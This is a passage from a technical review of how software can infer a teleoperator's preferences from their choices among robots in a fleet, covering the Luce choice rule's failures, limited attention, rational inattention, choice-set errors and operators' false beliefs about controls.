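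The rule assumes that the noise on each option is independent, so it fails when options share noise, as with two buses that differ only in colour. A commuter who is in the mood for one is in the mood for the other. Copying options causes errors only when some are copied more than others. In Yellott's example of a choice between coffee, tea and milk, replacing each cup with k identical cups leaves the probability of choosing coffee unchanged.

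Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give an example in which duplicates reverse the apparent order of preference. A traveller offered one bus and the train chooses the bus 60% of the time, whichever bus it is. Offered the train and three buses that differ only in colour, the traveller takes each bus 20% of the time and the train 40% of the time, so the train is now chosen more often than any single bus. With strengths of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, the Luce rule would give the train only 18%.

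The same numbers could arise in a fleet of four delivery robots, with three waiting at one blocked crossing and the fourth stuck at a kerb. The operator chooses the crossing 60% of the time and then picks one of the three robots there at random. Each robot at the crossing therefore gets 20% of the recorded choices, and the one at the kerb gets 40%. A scoring model fitted with the Luce rule puts the kerb 0.69 points above the crossing, although the operator's real preference puts the crossing 0.41 points higher. If the crossing usually holds up several robots at once, the software will learn this reversed order and apply it even when only one robot is waiting there.

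Options can also overlap in part. Gul and colleagues describe three airlines, one of which serves two destinations while the others serve one each. In a fleet, robot 1 might block both lanes of a path, while further along robot 2 blocks only the north lane and robot 3 only the south. If the operator picks a lane at random and then one of the robots blocking it at random, robot 1 gets 75% of the choices against either of the others alone and 50% against both. Given the 75% figures, the Luce rule predicts 60% against both.

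### Small advantages between similar options

The psychologist Amos Tversky coined the term *similarity effect* for the tendency of similar options to take choices from each other. Similarity also affects choices between two options. In an example from the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models*, someone is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. Offered Paris or Paris plus a dollar, they always take the extra dollar. But offered Rome or Paris plus a dollar, they still choose Rome about half the time, because the dollar hardly matters in that comparison.

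Under the Luce rule, the odds of choosing A over C equal the odds of choosing A over B times the odds of choosing B over C. Suppose someone picks a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip alone 99 times in 100, and picks Paris and Rome equally often. The rule then predicts that they will pick Paris plus a dollar over Rome 99 times in 100. Tversky's alternative, *elimination by aspects*, avoids this prediction. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it, repeating this until one option is left. The dollar decides the choice between the two Paris trips because it is the only aspect that differs, but it has little effect on the choice between Paris and Rome, which differ in many more important aspects.

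In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) develop a related theory in which two options with a given difference in value are easier to compare if they share features. Their measures of comparison difficulty predicted people's errors in experiments. The Luce rule cannot represent this effect, because the same difference in score always produces the same odds.

In a fleet, this can badly exaggerate small differences. Suppose robots 1 and 2 are stuck side by side at a kerb, and the operator picks robot 1 over robot 2 in 99% of cases because it has slightly less battery. Robot 3 is trapped in a crowd, and the operator picks it over robot 2 in 90% of cases. Robot 1's fitted score is then 4.6 points higher than robot 2's, while robot 3's is only 2.2 points higher, so the software would choose robot 1 over robot 3 every time. But the operator sees little difference between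 the two robots at the kerb, and would choose robot 3 over robot 1 in almost 90% of cases.

### Attraction and compromise

Under the Luce rule, a new option can only take choices away from the old ones. This property is called *regularity*. Huber, Payne and Puto reported violations of it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). In the *attraction effect*, adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, makes people choose A more often.

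Suppose the operator's screen lists how late each robot is and how much battery it has left:

| Robot | Minutes late | Battery left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 10% |
| 3 | 15 | 50% |
| 4 | 35 | 90% |

When only robots 1 and 2 are on the screen, the operator chooses each half the time. Then robot 3 appears, with the same battery level as robot 1 but less of a delay. It therefore needs help less than robot 1 does, but it is harder to compare with robot 2. An operator subject to the attraction effect would now choose robot 1 more than half the time, although nothing about robots 1 and 2 has changed.

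If robot 4 appears instead of robot 3, robot 1 becomes the middle option on both measures, which makes it more popular relative to robot 2. Simonson and Tversky attribute this *compromise effect* to an aversion to extremes. They attribute the attraction effect to contrast, meaning that an option looks better when the other options make its trade-offs look favourable.

Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Attribute Normalization*, describe a large empirical literature on choices that change with the options on offer. But researchers have had trouble reproducing one such effect, the attraction effect, when people look at actual products or pictures instead of tables of numbers. An operator who reads lateness and battery from a list may well be susceptible to it, while one who watches camera views is probably less susceptible.

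### Discounting similar trajectories

Duplicates are a particular problem for software that infers what people want from the way they move a robot. A robot arm can reach a cup along infinitely many *trajectories* (whole paths of movement), many of them almost identical. If there is much more room to the right of an obstacle than to the left, the ordinary Luce rule predicts that people will mostly go right, because more trajectories go that way.

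Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by the number of trajectories like it:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its total reward. The sum runs over all the available trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself, and s measures similarity. Leaving out a constant that cancels,

s(ξ, ξ′) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two trajectories' features, such as how close each comes to an obstacle. The parameter σ sets how different two trajectories must be to count as separate options, and the software estimates it from a sample of trajectories. For the buses, each bus has a similarity sum of 2 and the car has a sum of 1. With equal rewards, the weights are ½, ½ and 1, which gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The method builds on a rule by Gul and colleagues in which the chooser picks an attribute first and then an option that has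 it.

Bobu and colleagues tested the rule online with 77 people, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. In one group, which was offered one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. The other group was offered two more paths on the right, equally short. The ordinary rule predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the corrected rule predicted no change from 47.5%. The result was 41%, significantly more than the ordinary rule predicted (p < 0.05) and not significantly different from the corrected rule's prediction (p = 0.4).

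This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treated the 47.5% as exact, when it came from only 40 people. Allowing for chance variation in both groups gives a p-value of roughly 0.08 against the ordinary rule. The corrected rule is still the better guess, because the observed figure is much closer to its prediction and the duplicates problem was well known beforehand.

The researchers also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. Software can't sum over every possible trajectory, so it uses a sample, and a different sample can lead it to infer different preferences. With one person's demonstration of the laptop task, the corrected rule gave more consistent results than the ordinary rule for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations,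 the ordinary rule was more consistent. These results don't measure accuracy, because the researchers didn't know the participants' true preferences. In simulations, where they did know the preferences, each rule gave better inferences when the simulated people had chosen by that rule.

In a fleet, the correction would need features that show when two robots are stuck for the same reason. Position alone isn't enough, because one robot may be blocked while another a metre away is only waiting. Gul and colleagues argue that what counts as a duplicate depends on the chooser, not on the objects' physical properties. The correction also doesn't explain the attraction effect. Robot 3 in the table resembles robot 1, so adding it would lower robot 1's share under the corrected rule, whereas people tend to choose robot 1 more often.

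### Which failures matter if the software only takes the top score

Wrong probabilities do not in themselves harm a system that always picks the highest-scoring robot. In the blocked-lanes example, the system picks robot 1 whether that robot's probability is 50% or 60%.

Such a system only needs the scores to be in the right order. A fixed order exists only if the operator's choices satisfy *order independence*, which means that if robot 1 is chosen more often than robot 2 when both are available, it must also be chosen more often than robot 2 when each is offered separately alongside some other robot. Kohli and Jedidi note that duplicates violate even this mild condition, and they list experiments from the 1960s that found violations. McFadden shows that changing the shape of the noise doesn't help. Any rule that uses only the options' average scores, and not how similar the options are,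 has the same defect.

Duplicates and near-duplicates therefore still matter, because they distort the scores during fitting. The software could avoid the error at the crossing by treating the three waiting robots as one option during fitting. The scores would then reflect the 60–40 preference for the crossing and rank it correctly.

After that, the software should rank robots by score, not by how likely the operator is to choose them. Swamy and colleagues say their system switches to the robot with the highest predicted likelihood of being chosen. Under the Luce rule this is also the robot with the highest score, but under a rule that handles duplicates correctly it may not be. The robot at the kerb, for example, is the most likely single choice, at 40%, but the operator would rather help at the crossing, so a more accurate model of the operator would make this system choose worse.

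The attraction and compromise effects are less of a worry. The software scores each robot separately, so its ranking of robots 1 and 2 doesn't change when robot 3 appears, as an operator's might. These effects would bias the fitted scores only if some kinds of trouble usually appeared alongside a milder version of the same trouble.

Engineers can look for all these failures in the records from a small fleet. For example, they could compare the odds of choosing a given robot at the crossing over the one at the kerb when it is alone at the crossing and when two others are waiting there too. Under the Luce rule, the odds should be equal. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, work out what the rule implies for data that cover only some of the possible sets of options, as records from four robots do.

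No choice rule can help when rescuing one robot changes the value of rescuing another. This cannot happen in Scaled Autonomy, where the robots act in separate environments, but it can happen with delivery robots, which share pavements. Suppose two robots have jammed each other in a doorway. Freeing either would release both, for a gain of 3 points each, while freeing a robot stuck elsewhere would gain 4. Software that scores each robot by its own gain would send the operator to the lone robot first, gaining 4 points instead of 6. Engineers could add the number of other robots that each robot is blocking to the description of its state. The software could then learn to score robots higher when they block others, while still scoring them one at a time.

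## Limited attention and what choices among many robots reveal

A log of an operator's choices records a robot they looked at and passed over the same way as one they never saw. The Luce rule treats both as rejected. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, notes that ordinary choice data don't separate what people value from what they perceive.

We can't infer a person's preferences from their choices without some assumption about which options they noticed. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) points out that we can always explain a choice by claiming that the person ignored every other option, in which case it reveals nothing about their preferences. Even perfectly consistent choices could come from a person who noticed only the option they chose each time.

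### Four glances among twelve robots

Suppose that one of twelve robots needs help and the other eleven are fine. The operator glances at four robots at random. If the robot in need is among them, the operator always takes it over, and otherwise they take over one of the four at random. They see the robot in need with probability 4/12, so they choose it a third of the time. The other two thirds of their choices are spread evenly over the other eleven, at about 6% each.

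A Luce model that assumes full attention looks for the score gap g that reproduces these figures:

e^g / (e^g + 11) = 1/3

This gives e^g = 5.5 and a gap of 1.7. More data would only reduce the software's uncertainty around 1.7. The gap is the same whether the robot has a flat battery or is lying on a level crossing, because how urgently it needs help has no effect on where the operator happens to glance.

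With k glances in a fleet of n robots, the gap is ln[k(n − 1)/(n − k)]. For four glances, this gives:

| Fleet size | Chance that the operator picks the robot in need | Score gap in a full-attention Luce model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | no upper limit |
| 6 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 8 | 50% | 1.9 |
| 12 | 33% | 1.7 |
| 24 | 17% | 1.5 |

An operator who looks at every robot but chooses noisily also does worse with a larger fleet, though under the Luce rule their score gap stays the same. So if the gap shrinks as the fleet grows, the operator may be running out of attention.

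When an operator glances at robots at random, the ranking inferred from their choices is still correct. Suppose one robot is trapped in a crowd, another is stuck at a kerb, and the other ten are fine. The operator would always help the trapped robot first if they saw both. They choose the trapped robot 33% of the time, the one at the kerb 24% of the time, and each of the others about 4% of the time. The Luce model ranks the three kinds of robot correctly, but it scores the trapped robot only 0.3 points above the one at the kerb, however much worse being trapped is.

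The software only needs to rank the robots correctly to choose among them, so it would send the operator to the trapped robot every time. This is the best case for Scaled Autonomy, because the software corrects every error the operator makes by not looking.

### When attention follows movement

The ranking can go wrong if some robots attract more attention than others. Suppose that robot 1 is stuck and motionless, while robot 2 is lurching backwards and forwards at a kerb. The operator would help robot 1 first if they noticed both, but they notice robot 1 only 20% of the time and robot 2 80% of the time. They therefore choose robot 1 in 20% of cases. They choose robot 2 when they notice it and miss robot 1, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. In the other 16%, they notice neither.

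A Luce model fitted to these choices rates robot 2 above robot 1 by ln(64/20), or 1.2 points, because it treats what catches the operator's eye as what the operator wants. Automatic choice makes things worse, because the unaided operator went to robot 1 first a fifth of the time, but the software will never send them there first while robot 2 is lurching.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes they compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

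Some evidence suggests that operators' attention is uneven in this way. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, tracked the eyes of 12 novices who watched eight minutes of recorded video from two robots, with three camera views of each. The researchers counted how often participants' gaze jumped to the other robot during each of that robot's activities, and compared this with the time the robot spent on the activity. Fine work with the gripper attracted more of these jumps than its duration would predict, and idle robots attracted fewer. One participant described getting bored when a robot became stuck, and looking again when it seemed to have discovered something.

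Movement alone doesn't explain the results, because robots that were just driving around also attracted less than their share of attention. The participants had no robots to rescue, and the researchers asked them to talk aloud to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked. Still, a delivery robot that has quietly stopped is the sort they tended not to look at, and it may be the one that most needs help.

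### Choosing the best of what was noticed

In a *consideration-set* model, the operator notices some of the robots and picks the best of those. The model needs a rule for how the noticed set changes when the fleet changes. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option the person hadn't noticed doesn't change which options they notice. They call a rule with this property an *attention filter*.

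This lets us infer a preference when a choice changes. Suppose the operator would pick robot 3, but then robot 5 frees itself, nothing else changes, and the operator picks robot 8 instead. If they hadn't noticed robot 5, they would still have picked robot 3. So they must have noticed robot 5 and preferred robot 3 to it. We can't tell whether they prefer robot 3 or robot 8, because they may have overlooked robot 8 the first time or robot 3 the second.

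Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which limited attention makes a person's choices a misleading guide to their preferences. A shopper looks only in the first aisle of a supermarket, which holds two products. They like product T best, then X, then Z, then Y. The shop always puts Y and Z in the first aisle when it has them. X is too bulky to go beside Y, and T goes there only if there is space left. The shopper therefore never buys X while Y is on sale, and buys Y when X and Y are the only products. An observer could conclude that the shopper prefers Y to X, although they prefer X.

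When the shop has all four products, the shopper buys Z. If Y sells out, X moves into the first aisle and they buy X, which reveals that they prefer Z to Y. If Z also sells out, T moves in and they buy T, which reveals that they prefer X to Z. So they prefer X to Y after all. A screen that shows only the first few robots on a list could hide an operator's preferences in the same way.

The attention filter could also explain the attraction effect. Adding a slightly worse version of an option may make people notice the original option without changing how much they like it.

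This method assumes that the operator's attention is steady. With random glances, the operator might have switched from robot 3 to robot 8 by luck. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, deal with this by giving every option a fixed probability γ of being noticed. The probability of choosing robot a is then

P(a) = γ(a) × Π (1 − γ(b))

where the product runs over every robot b that the operator prefers to a. In words, the operator has to notice a and miss everything better. The 20% and 64% for the motionless and lurching robots come from this formula.

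The formula also shows how to infer the operator's true preference. When the lurching robot recovers, the operator's chance of choosing the motionless one stays at 20%. When the motionless robot recovers, their chance of choosing the lurching one rises from 64% to 80%. In this model, one robot's recovery raises the chance of choosing another only if the operator prefers to help the one that recovered, so the operator must prefer to help the motionless robot.

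How often the operator chooses each robot is a poor guide to preference here. Which of two robots they choose more often can even depend on what other robots are in the fleet. Suppose a third robot is spinning in circles, and the operator notices it 80% of the time and ranks it between the other two. The motionless robot still gets 20% of the choices, but the lurching one falls from 64% to 13%, so the operator now chooses the motionless robot more often even though their preferences haven't changed.

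We can recover attention too, if the log includes moments when the operator takes over no robot at all. Write N(a,b) for the probability that the operator does nothing when only robots a and b need help. Then

γ(a) = 1 − √[N(a,b) × N(a,c) / N(b,c)]

Suppose the operator does nothing 16% of the time when robots 1 and 2 need help, 40% of the time for robots 1 and 3, and 10% of the time for robots 2 and 3. The formula gives 1 − √0.64 = 0.2, so the operator notices robot 1 a fifth of the time. The method would not work on the records in Scaled Autonomy, where the operator was always steering some robot.

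The published version of the paper, by Manzini and Mariotti (2014), proves that this is the only choice rule with two properties that engineers could test. The first is that, for any two options, removing one changes how often people choose the other, but not the other way around. The second is that the size of this change doesn't depend on what else is available.

The fixed γ is the model's weak point for fleets. It implies that an operator is as likely to notice a stuck robot among twelve as among four, but assisted choice is needed because operators are more likely to miss one in a larger fleet. Manzini and Mariotti cite evidence from shopping that people notice different brands independently, but a shopper has more time than someone supervising moving robots. They also prove that if attention can vary freely with the set of options, the model can fit any choices and therefore explains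 none. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention a compromise by Lleras and colleagues, in which people who notice a product on a crowded shelf will also notice it on an emptier one. This is probably closer to how a growing fleet affects an operator.

### Paying for information

*Rational inattention*, an approach introduced by the economist Christopher Sims, assumes that people ration their attention sensibly. The operator knows that all twelve robots are there but not how much trouble each is in. They start with a *prior*, a set of beliefs about how likely each situation is, and can use some of their limited attention to learn more.

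The cost is λ times the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that equals the logarithm of the number of possibilities when all are equally likely. This is roughly like adding a fixed cost for each yes-or-no question. The operator can ask about anything and stops when another answer isn't worth that cost.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, proved that such an operator chooses robot i with probability

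P(i) = P⁰(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ P⁰(j) exp(v(j)/λ)

Here v(i) is the value of helping robot i now, and P⁰(i) is the probability that the operator chooses robot i, averaged over the situations they expect. The weights P⁰(i) depend on the operator's prior and the cost of information, but not on the robots' current state. If the operator has no reason in advance to tell the robots apart, the weights are equal and cancel, which leaves the Luce rule with 1/λ in place of β.

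Unequal weights distort what the software learns. Suppose that λ is 1, that helping robot 9 is worth 3, and that helping any of the other eleven robots is worth 0. With equal weights, the operator picks robot 9 in 65% of cases. But if robot 9 works in a quiet district where it rarely gets into trouble, its weight might be only 1%, against 9% for each of the others. The operator then picks it in 17% of cases. A Luce model fitted to these choices finds a gap of 0.8 instead of 3, because each fitted score is really a sum:

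φ̂(i) = v(i)/λ + ln P⁰(i)

For robot 9, the second term is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, relative to the other robots. The software has wrongly learned that trouble in the quiet district matters less, because the operator expected trouble there to be rarer.

Engineers can separate the two terms if the log records the robots' real states. Suppose that robots 4 and 9 have the same problem. Their values cancel in the formula, so if the operator picks robot 4 nine times as often, the difference comes from expectations. Adding ln 9, or 2.2, to robot 9's score restores the gap of 3. This works only if the two robots are equally worth helping, and they wouldn't be if robot 9 were carrying medicine.

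Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, study how much an outside observer can learn from a person's choices without knowing the person's prior. If the factors that the observer can measure vary enough, the observer can recover how they affect value, even if the prior is wrong. The observer can also recover the prior if no unmeasured differences affect people's choices. Otherwise, the observer can recover it only by assuming that it is close to the truth. An engineer who pools several operators' logs should therefore be cautious about separating what the operators expected from how they differ. Choices also reveal very little about options that people never pick, and a rationally inattentive person can rule out an option if it looks bad enough in advance.

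Rational inattention and random glances predict different responses to emergencies. If the value of helping robot 9 rises from 3 to 8, a rationally inattentive operator picks it in 97% of cases, even with a weight of 1%. An operator with four random glances still picks it a third of the time.

Which model is better probably depends on the screen. Rational inattention assumes the operator can find out whether any robot is in serious danger with about as much attention as one question takes. An alarm makes this possible. With twelve camera views and no alarm, the operator has to look at each view in turn, and a model of random glances is more accurate.

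The model also handles the buses that differ only in colour. A rationally inattentive traveller who knows in advance that two buses are equally good ignores one of them, so repainting half the fleet doesn't increase bus travel.

In a related model, Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, shows that when the options themselves are hard to identify, people's choices shift towards the characteristics most common among those options. If most of the robots on a screen are waiting at doors, the operator may take over many waiting robots without judging that they need help. Engh also shows that a designer can improve matters without estimating anyone's utility, by giving more exposure to the kinds of option people already tend to choose. In a fleet, this would work only if the operator's existing choices didn't themselves depend on which robots attract attention.

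### When the software has the wrong choice set

Software that infers a person's utility function makes a similar mistake when it assumes the wrong set of options. Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by whether the assumed set leaves out real options, adds unreal ones or does both, and by whether the best option was available to the person.

They tested each class of error with a simulated person who demonstrated routes to a goal across a grid containing patches of lava. The person picked the best route from a limited set. The software inferred how much the person disliked lava and long routes, but assumed a different set. *Regret* is the utility lost by planning with this inference instead of the one the software would have made with the right choice set:

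| Class | Options the software assumes | Was the best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of the person's options, plus others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's options, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some of the person's options, plus others | No | 2.06 |

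A negative regret means the mistake happened to help. The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few errors with very high regret, the worst at 24.7.

In these disasters, the software learned roughly the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose an operator notices only two robots, one a minute late and the other two minutes late, and takes over the later one. The software assumes that the operator chose between that robot and three others that were 10, 15 and 20 minutes late. It leaves out the robot that was one minute late, perhaps because that robot had reported no fault. The chosen robot is the least late in this set, so the software infers that the operator prefers to help robots that are nearly on time.

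Freedman and colleagues chose most of their choice sets at random, although people don't overlook options at random. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as a human might, while the software also considered a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. This small difference produced a regret of 0.67. The researchers suggest giving the software a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes the disastrous class less likely.

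Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) recommend the opposite in *I Know What You Meant*. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but the arm is so hard to control that their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee.

Suppose the software considers two possible rewards, the share of the coffee that stays in the cup and the share that spills, with a β of 4. If it assumes the person could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, this one demonstration gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that they like spilling coffee. If it assumes they could only have spilled 75 or 100%, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that they want the cup upright. The larger choice set includes all of the person's real options, but the extra ones reverse the conclusion.

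Jonnavittula and Losey prove a more general result for a person who always picks their best available option. If software overestimates the set of options the person had, it can infer the wrong utility function with certainty, because adding an option the person didn't have can rule out the true utility function. Software that underestimates the set will at worst learn nothing. The best option in a set is also the best in any smaller set that contains it, so leaving out options never counts against the true utility function.

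The two papers' results also differ on confidence. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, choice sets that were too small tended to make the software overconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey prove that such sets make it too cautious. The difference may arise because the proof assumes perfect choice and Freedman and colleagues' software assumed noisy choice, although Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations matched their proof at several levels of noise.

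Someone who is trying to do well seldom demonstrates the worst they can do. If a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Because demonstrations may not reveal a person's limits, the software generates alternatives that the person could probably have managed, by adding small errors to their movements or by making their joystick inputs sparser or steadier.

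Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with 10 students, who used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. The students had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker, and carry coffee, and the researchers made each task too hard to demonstrate properly. When the software assumed the students could do anything, it learned to copy their flawed attempts. The new method inferred the intended reward more accurately and produced nearly ideal movements, and the students rated it significantly higher (p < 0.01). The study was small and the researchers created the limitations themselves, so it shows that the method can work when people's limits are severe, but is weaker evidence about milder limits.

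In a fleet, software that uses a complete log will include every robot the operator noticed and some they didn't. This rules out class B3 but not the error in the coffee example. The remedy is to drop robots the operator probably never saw and keep those they saw and rejected. If the software had a record of which four robots the operator had glanced at, it could restrict the sum in the Luce rule to those four. It would then find that the operator picks the robot in need every time they see it, and the gap would no longer stop at 1.7.

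An eye tracker or a record of which camera views were open could supply this information. Neither is perfect, since people can look at a robot without noticing what is wrong with it.

### Can the software learn from a small fleet?

Scaled Autonomy does not estimate attention because it assumes that users attend fully to all four robots. The 2026 gaze study by Zhou and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this assumption, since people concentrated on a few of the six camera views even with only two robots to watch. The study did not test larger fleets or whether people missed anything important.

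Scaled Autonomy logs a choice at every timestep, which probably adds to the problem. An operator who spends twenty seconds guiding one robot round a bin appears to reject the other three repeatedly, but may not have looked at them in that time. Engineers could reduce this error by fitting the model only to the moments when the operator switches robots, since the operator is more likely to have compared them then.

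Small fleets are still the better place to learn what an operator values. In the rational-inattention formula, value counts for less as the cost of information, λ, rises, while expectations keep their full influence. Suppose helping robot 9 is worth 3 and helping robot 4 is worth 1, and their weights are again 1% and 9%. If λ is 0.5 in a small fleet, robot 9's fitted score is 1.8 points higher than robot 4's, which is the right order. If λ doubles to 1 because the operator of a large fleet is stretched, robot 9's score is 0.2 points lower, even if the weights stay the same. Scores from the small fleet would be closer to what the operator values, although different scores would best predict the operator's behaviour with twelve robots.

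Engineers can check this by recording the same operator with two, four and six robots. If the score gap between two kinds of trouble is about the same in all three fleets, the operator is probably still paying enough attention. If the gap shrinks as the fleet grows, the operator may be looking at fewer robots or choosing more carelessly, and engineers can tell which only from a record of where the operator looked.

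Another solution is to have someone else watch the robots. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robot arms. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets them and presses a key when one needs help. A teleoperator then takes over that robot through a virtual-reality headset, and so no longer has to watch the fleet. Success rates on four tasks reached 80–95%, so the arrangement is workable, but it needs twice as many people per robot as Scaled Autonomy's.

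The software in this system also learns to predict takeovers, and its training data have the weakness described above. Zhai and colleagues use the moments when the floor operator called for a takeover as examples of robots needing help, and moments from normal autonomous operation as examples of robots that don't. If the floor operator overlooks a robot in trouble, the data can count it as not needing help. The predictor would then be least likely to call for help in the situations that people tend to miss.

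At Waymo's ratio of one remote assistant to 43 cars, nobody could watch every vehicle closely, so a system has to rely on alerts. Alerts make the choice set easier to establish, because the operator chooses among the robots that have raised them, and the software can identify those robots. But a robot that fails without raising an alert never appears in the records.

Software can also request the operator's attention and hand over control only when the operator is in a suitable state. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) models this by including the operator's level of attention in the state of the system, along with the state of the robot. In one example, a robot arm is clearing a table, and full attention takes the operator twice as much effort as inattention. The operator raises the success rate from 50% to 75%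 for large objects, but only from 85% to 95% for small ones, so a request for attention is easier to justify when the next object is large.

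## Errors that repeat: false beliefs, attitudes to risk and habits

An operator who has looked at every robot in the fleet can still make the same mistake repeatedly. They may believe that a robot waiting for a door is stuck, prefer a rescue that is sure to work over a more valuable one that could fail, or always start at the top of the screen. Noisy rationality treats each of these choices as an independent random error, so software that relies on this assumption misjudges both what the operator will do next and how much their past choices reveal.

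### How repeated errors make software overconfident

Suppose software is trying to work out whether an operator sees value in helping robots at doors. An operator who does will take over a robot at a door 80% of the time, and one who doesn't will do so 20% of the time, by mistake. If the two possibilities start out equally likely and the mistakes are independent, each takeover multiplies the odds that the operator sees value in helping by four.

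Now suppose that 10% of the operators who see no value in helping waiting robots can't tell a waiting robot from a stuck one, so they also take it over 80% of the time. The odds that the operator values this help are then very different:

| Takeovers in a row | Odds if all mistakes are independent | Odds if 10% have the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
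| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 9.9 to 1 |
| 10 | about a million to 1 | 10 to 1 |

When the model allows for the false belief, the odds in favour of the preference can never pass 10 to 1, because a run of takeovers fits the belief just as well as it fits the preference. Recording more choices at doors therefore doesn't help. Software that assumes independent mistakes would give the preference a probability of almost 1 after ten takeovers, when there is still a 1 in 11 chance that the operator holds the false belief.

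People face a similar problem when they combine their own judgment with an AI's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that a person has to know how the two judgments depend on each other to combine them well.

### Wrong beliefs about the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model an operator who acts almost optimally, but for a machine that works differently from the real one. A machine's *dynamics* are the rule giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The operator has their own version of this rule, T, and chooses by noisy rationality with Q-values based on T:

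Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s,a)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

Here γ is a discount that gives later utility less weight, and V(s) is the value of being in state s for someone who chooses noisily. The sum runs over the available actions.

Utility inference usually assumes that T matches the real dynamics and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues instead give people tasks for which R is known and solve for T. Their software adjusts T, along with a separate Q for each task, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty for violating the first equation.

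One task isn't enough to infer what an operator believes the controls do. If the operator's only task is to reach a doorway, the software could explain anything they press by supposing they believe that every button moves the robot towards the doorway. With several destinations, the software has to explain the operator's behaviour for all of them with a single set of beliefs, T.

Knowing the tasks also matters. In one of the paper's simulations, a method that estimated utilities and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that had first learned the beliefs from known tasks.

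Once the software has T, it can help without knowing the operator's utility function. It works out where the operator expected their command to take the machine, and then sends the command that really leads there:

a = arg min D( T(s′ | s, a_H) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) )

Here a_H is the operator's command, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose an operator believes that a full push on the joystick moves a robot one metre, but it moves the robot two. They push halfway, expecting the robot to move half a metre. The software sends a quarter push instead, and the robot moves half a metre.

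Reddy and colleagues tested this with 12 people who played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites served as a separate task. After some practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The players' actions best suited a game that ran more slowly than the real one and had weaker forces.

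With assistance, players landed successfully far more often (F(1,11) = 109.58, p < 0.0001) and crashed less (F(1,11) = 126.33, p < 0.0001). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that they had avoided crashing rose only from 1.17 to 3.00, so the game was evidently still hard.

This is good evidence that the correction works, but weaker evidence that the players had a false belief. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real dynamics but lack the mental capacity to plan with them. A player with slow reactions would also act like someone who believed the game was slower. The assistance cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. The study had no condition that only made the controls gentler, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from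 gentler controls alone.

The method also assumes that the operator's beliefs stay fixed. Suppose the operator learns how the joystick really responds and starts giving a quarter push to move half a metre. Software that still uses the old T will treat this as a request for a quarter of a metre and send an eighth of a push, so the robot will stop short.

In principle, the same inference could uncover the mistake about doors, because "this robot will stay here unless I help" is a belief about dynamics. A label saying "waiting for door" might correct the mistake, but translating the operator's commands wouldn't, because the operator would still be driving a robot that didn't need help.

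### Slips at the controls

Operators who know how a machine works can still send it the wrong command. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, studied this with a sip-and-puff device, a tube that people with severe motor impairments use to control a wheelchair with their breath. Its four signals are hard sip, soft sip, hard puff and soft puff.

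Their model separates the action a that the person wants, the signal i that they mean to give, and the signal m that the device measures:

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) Σ P(m | i) P(i | a)

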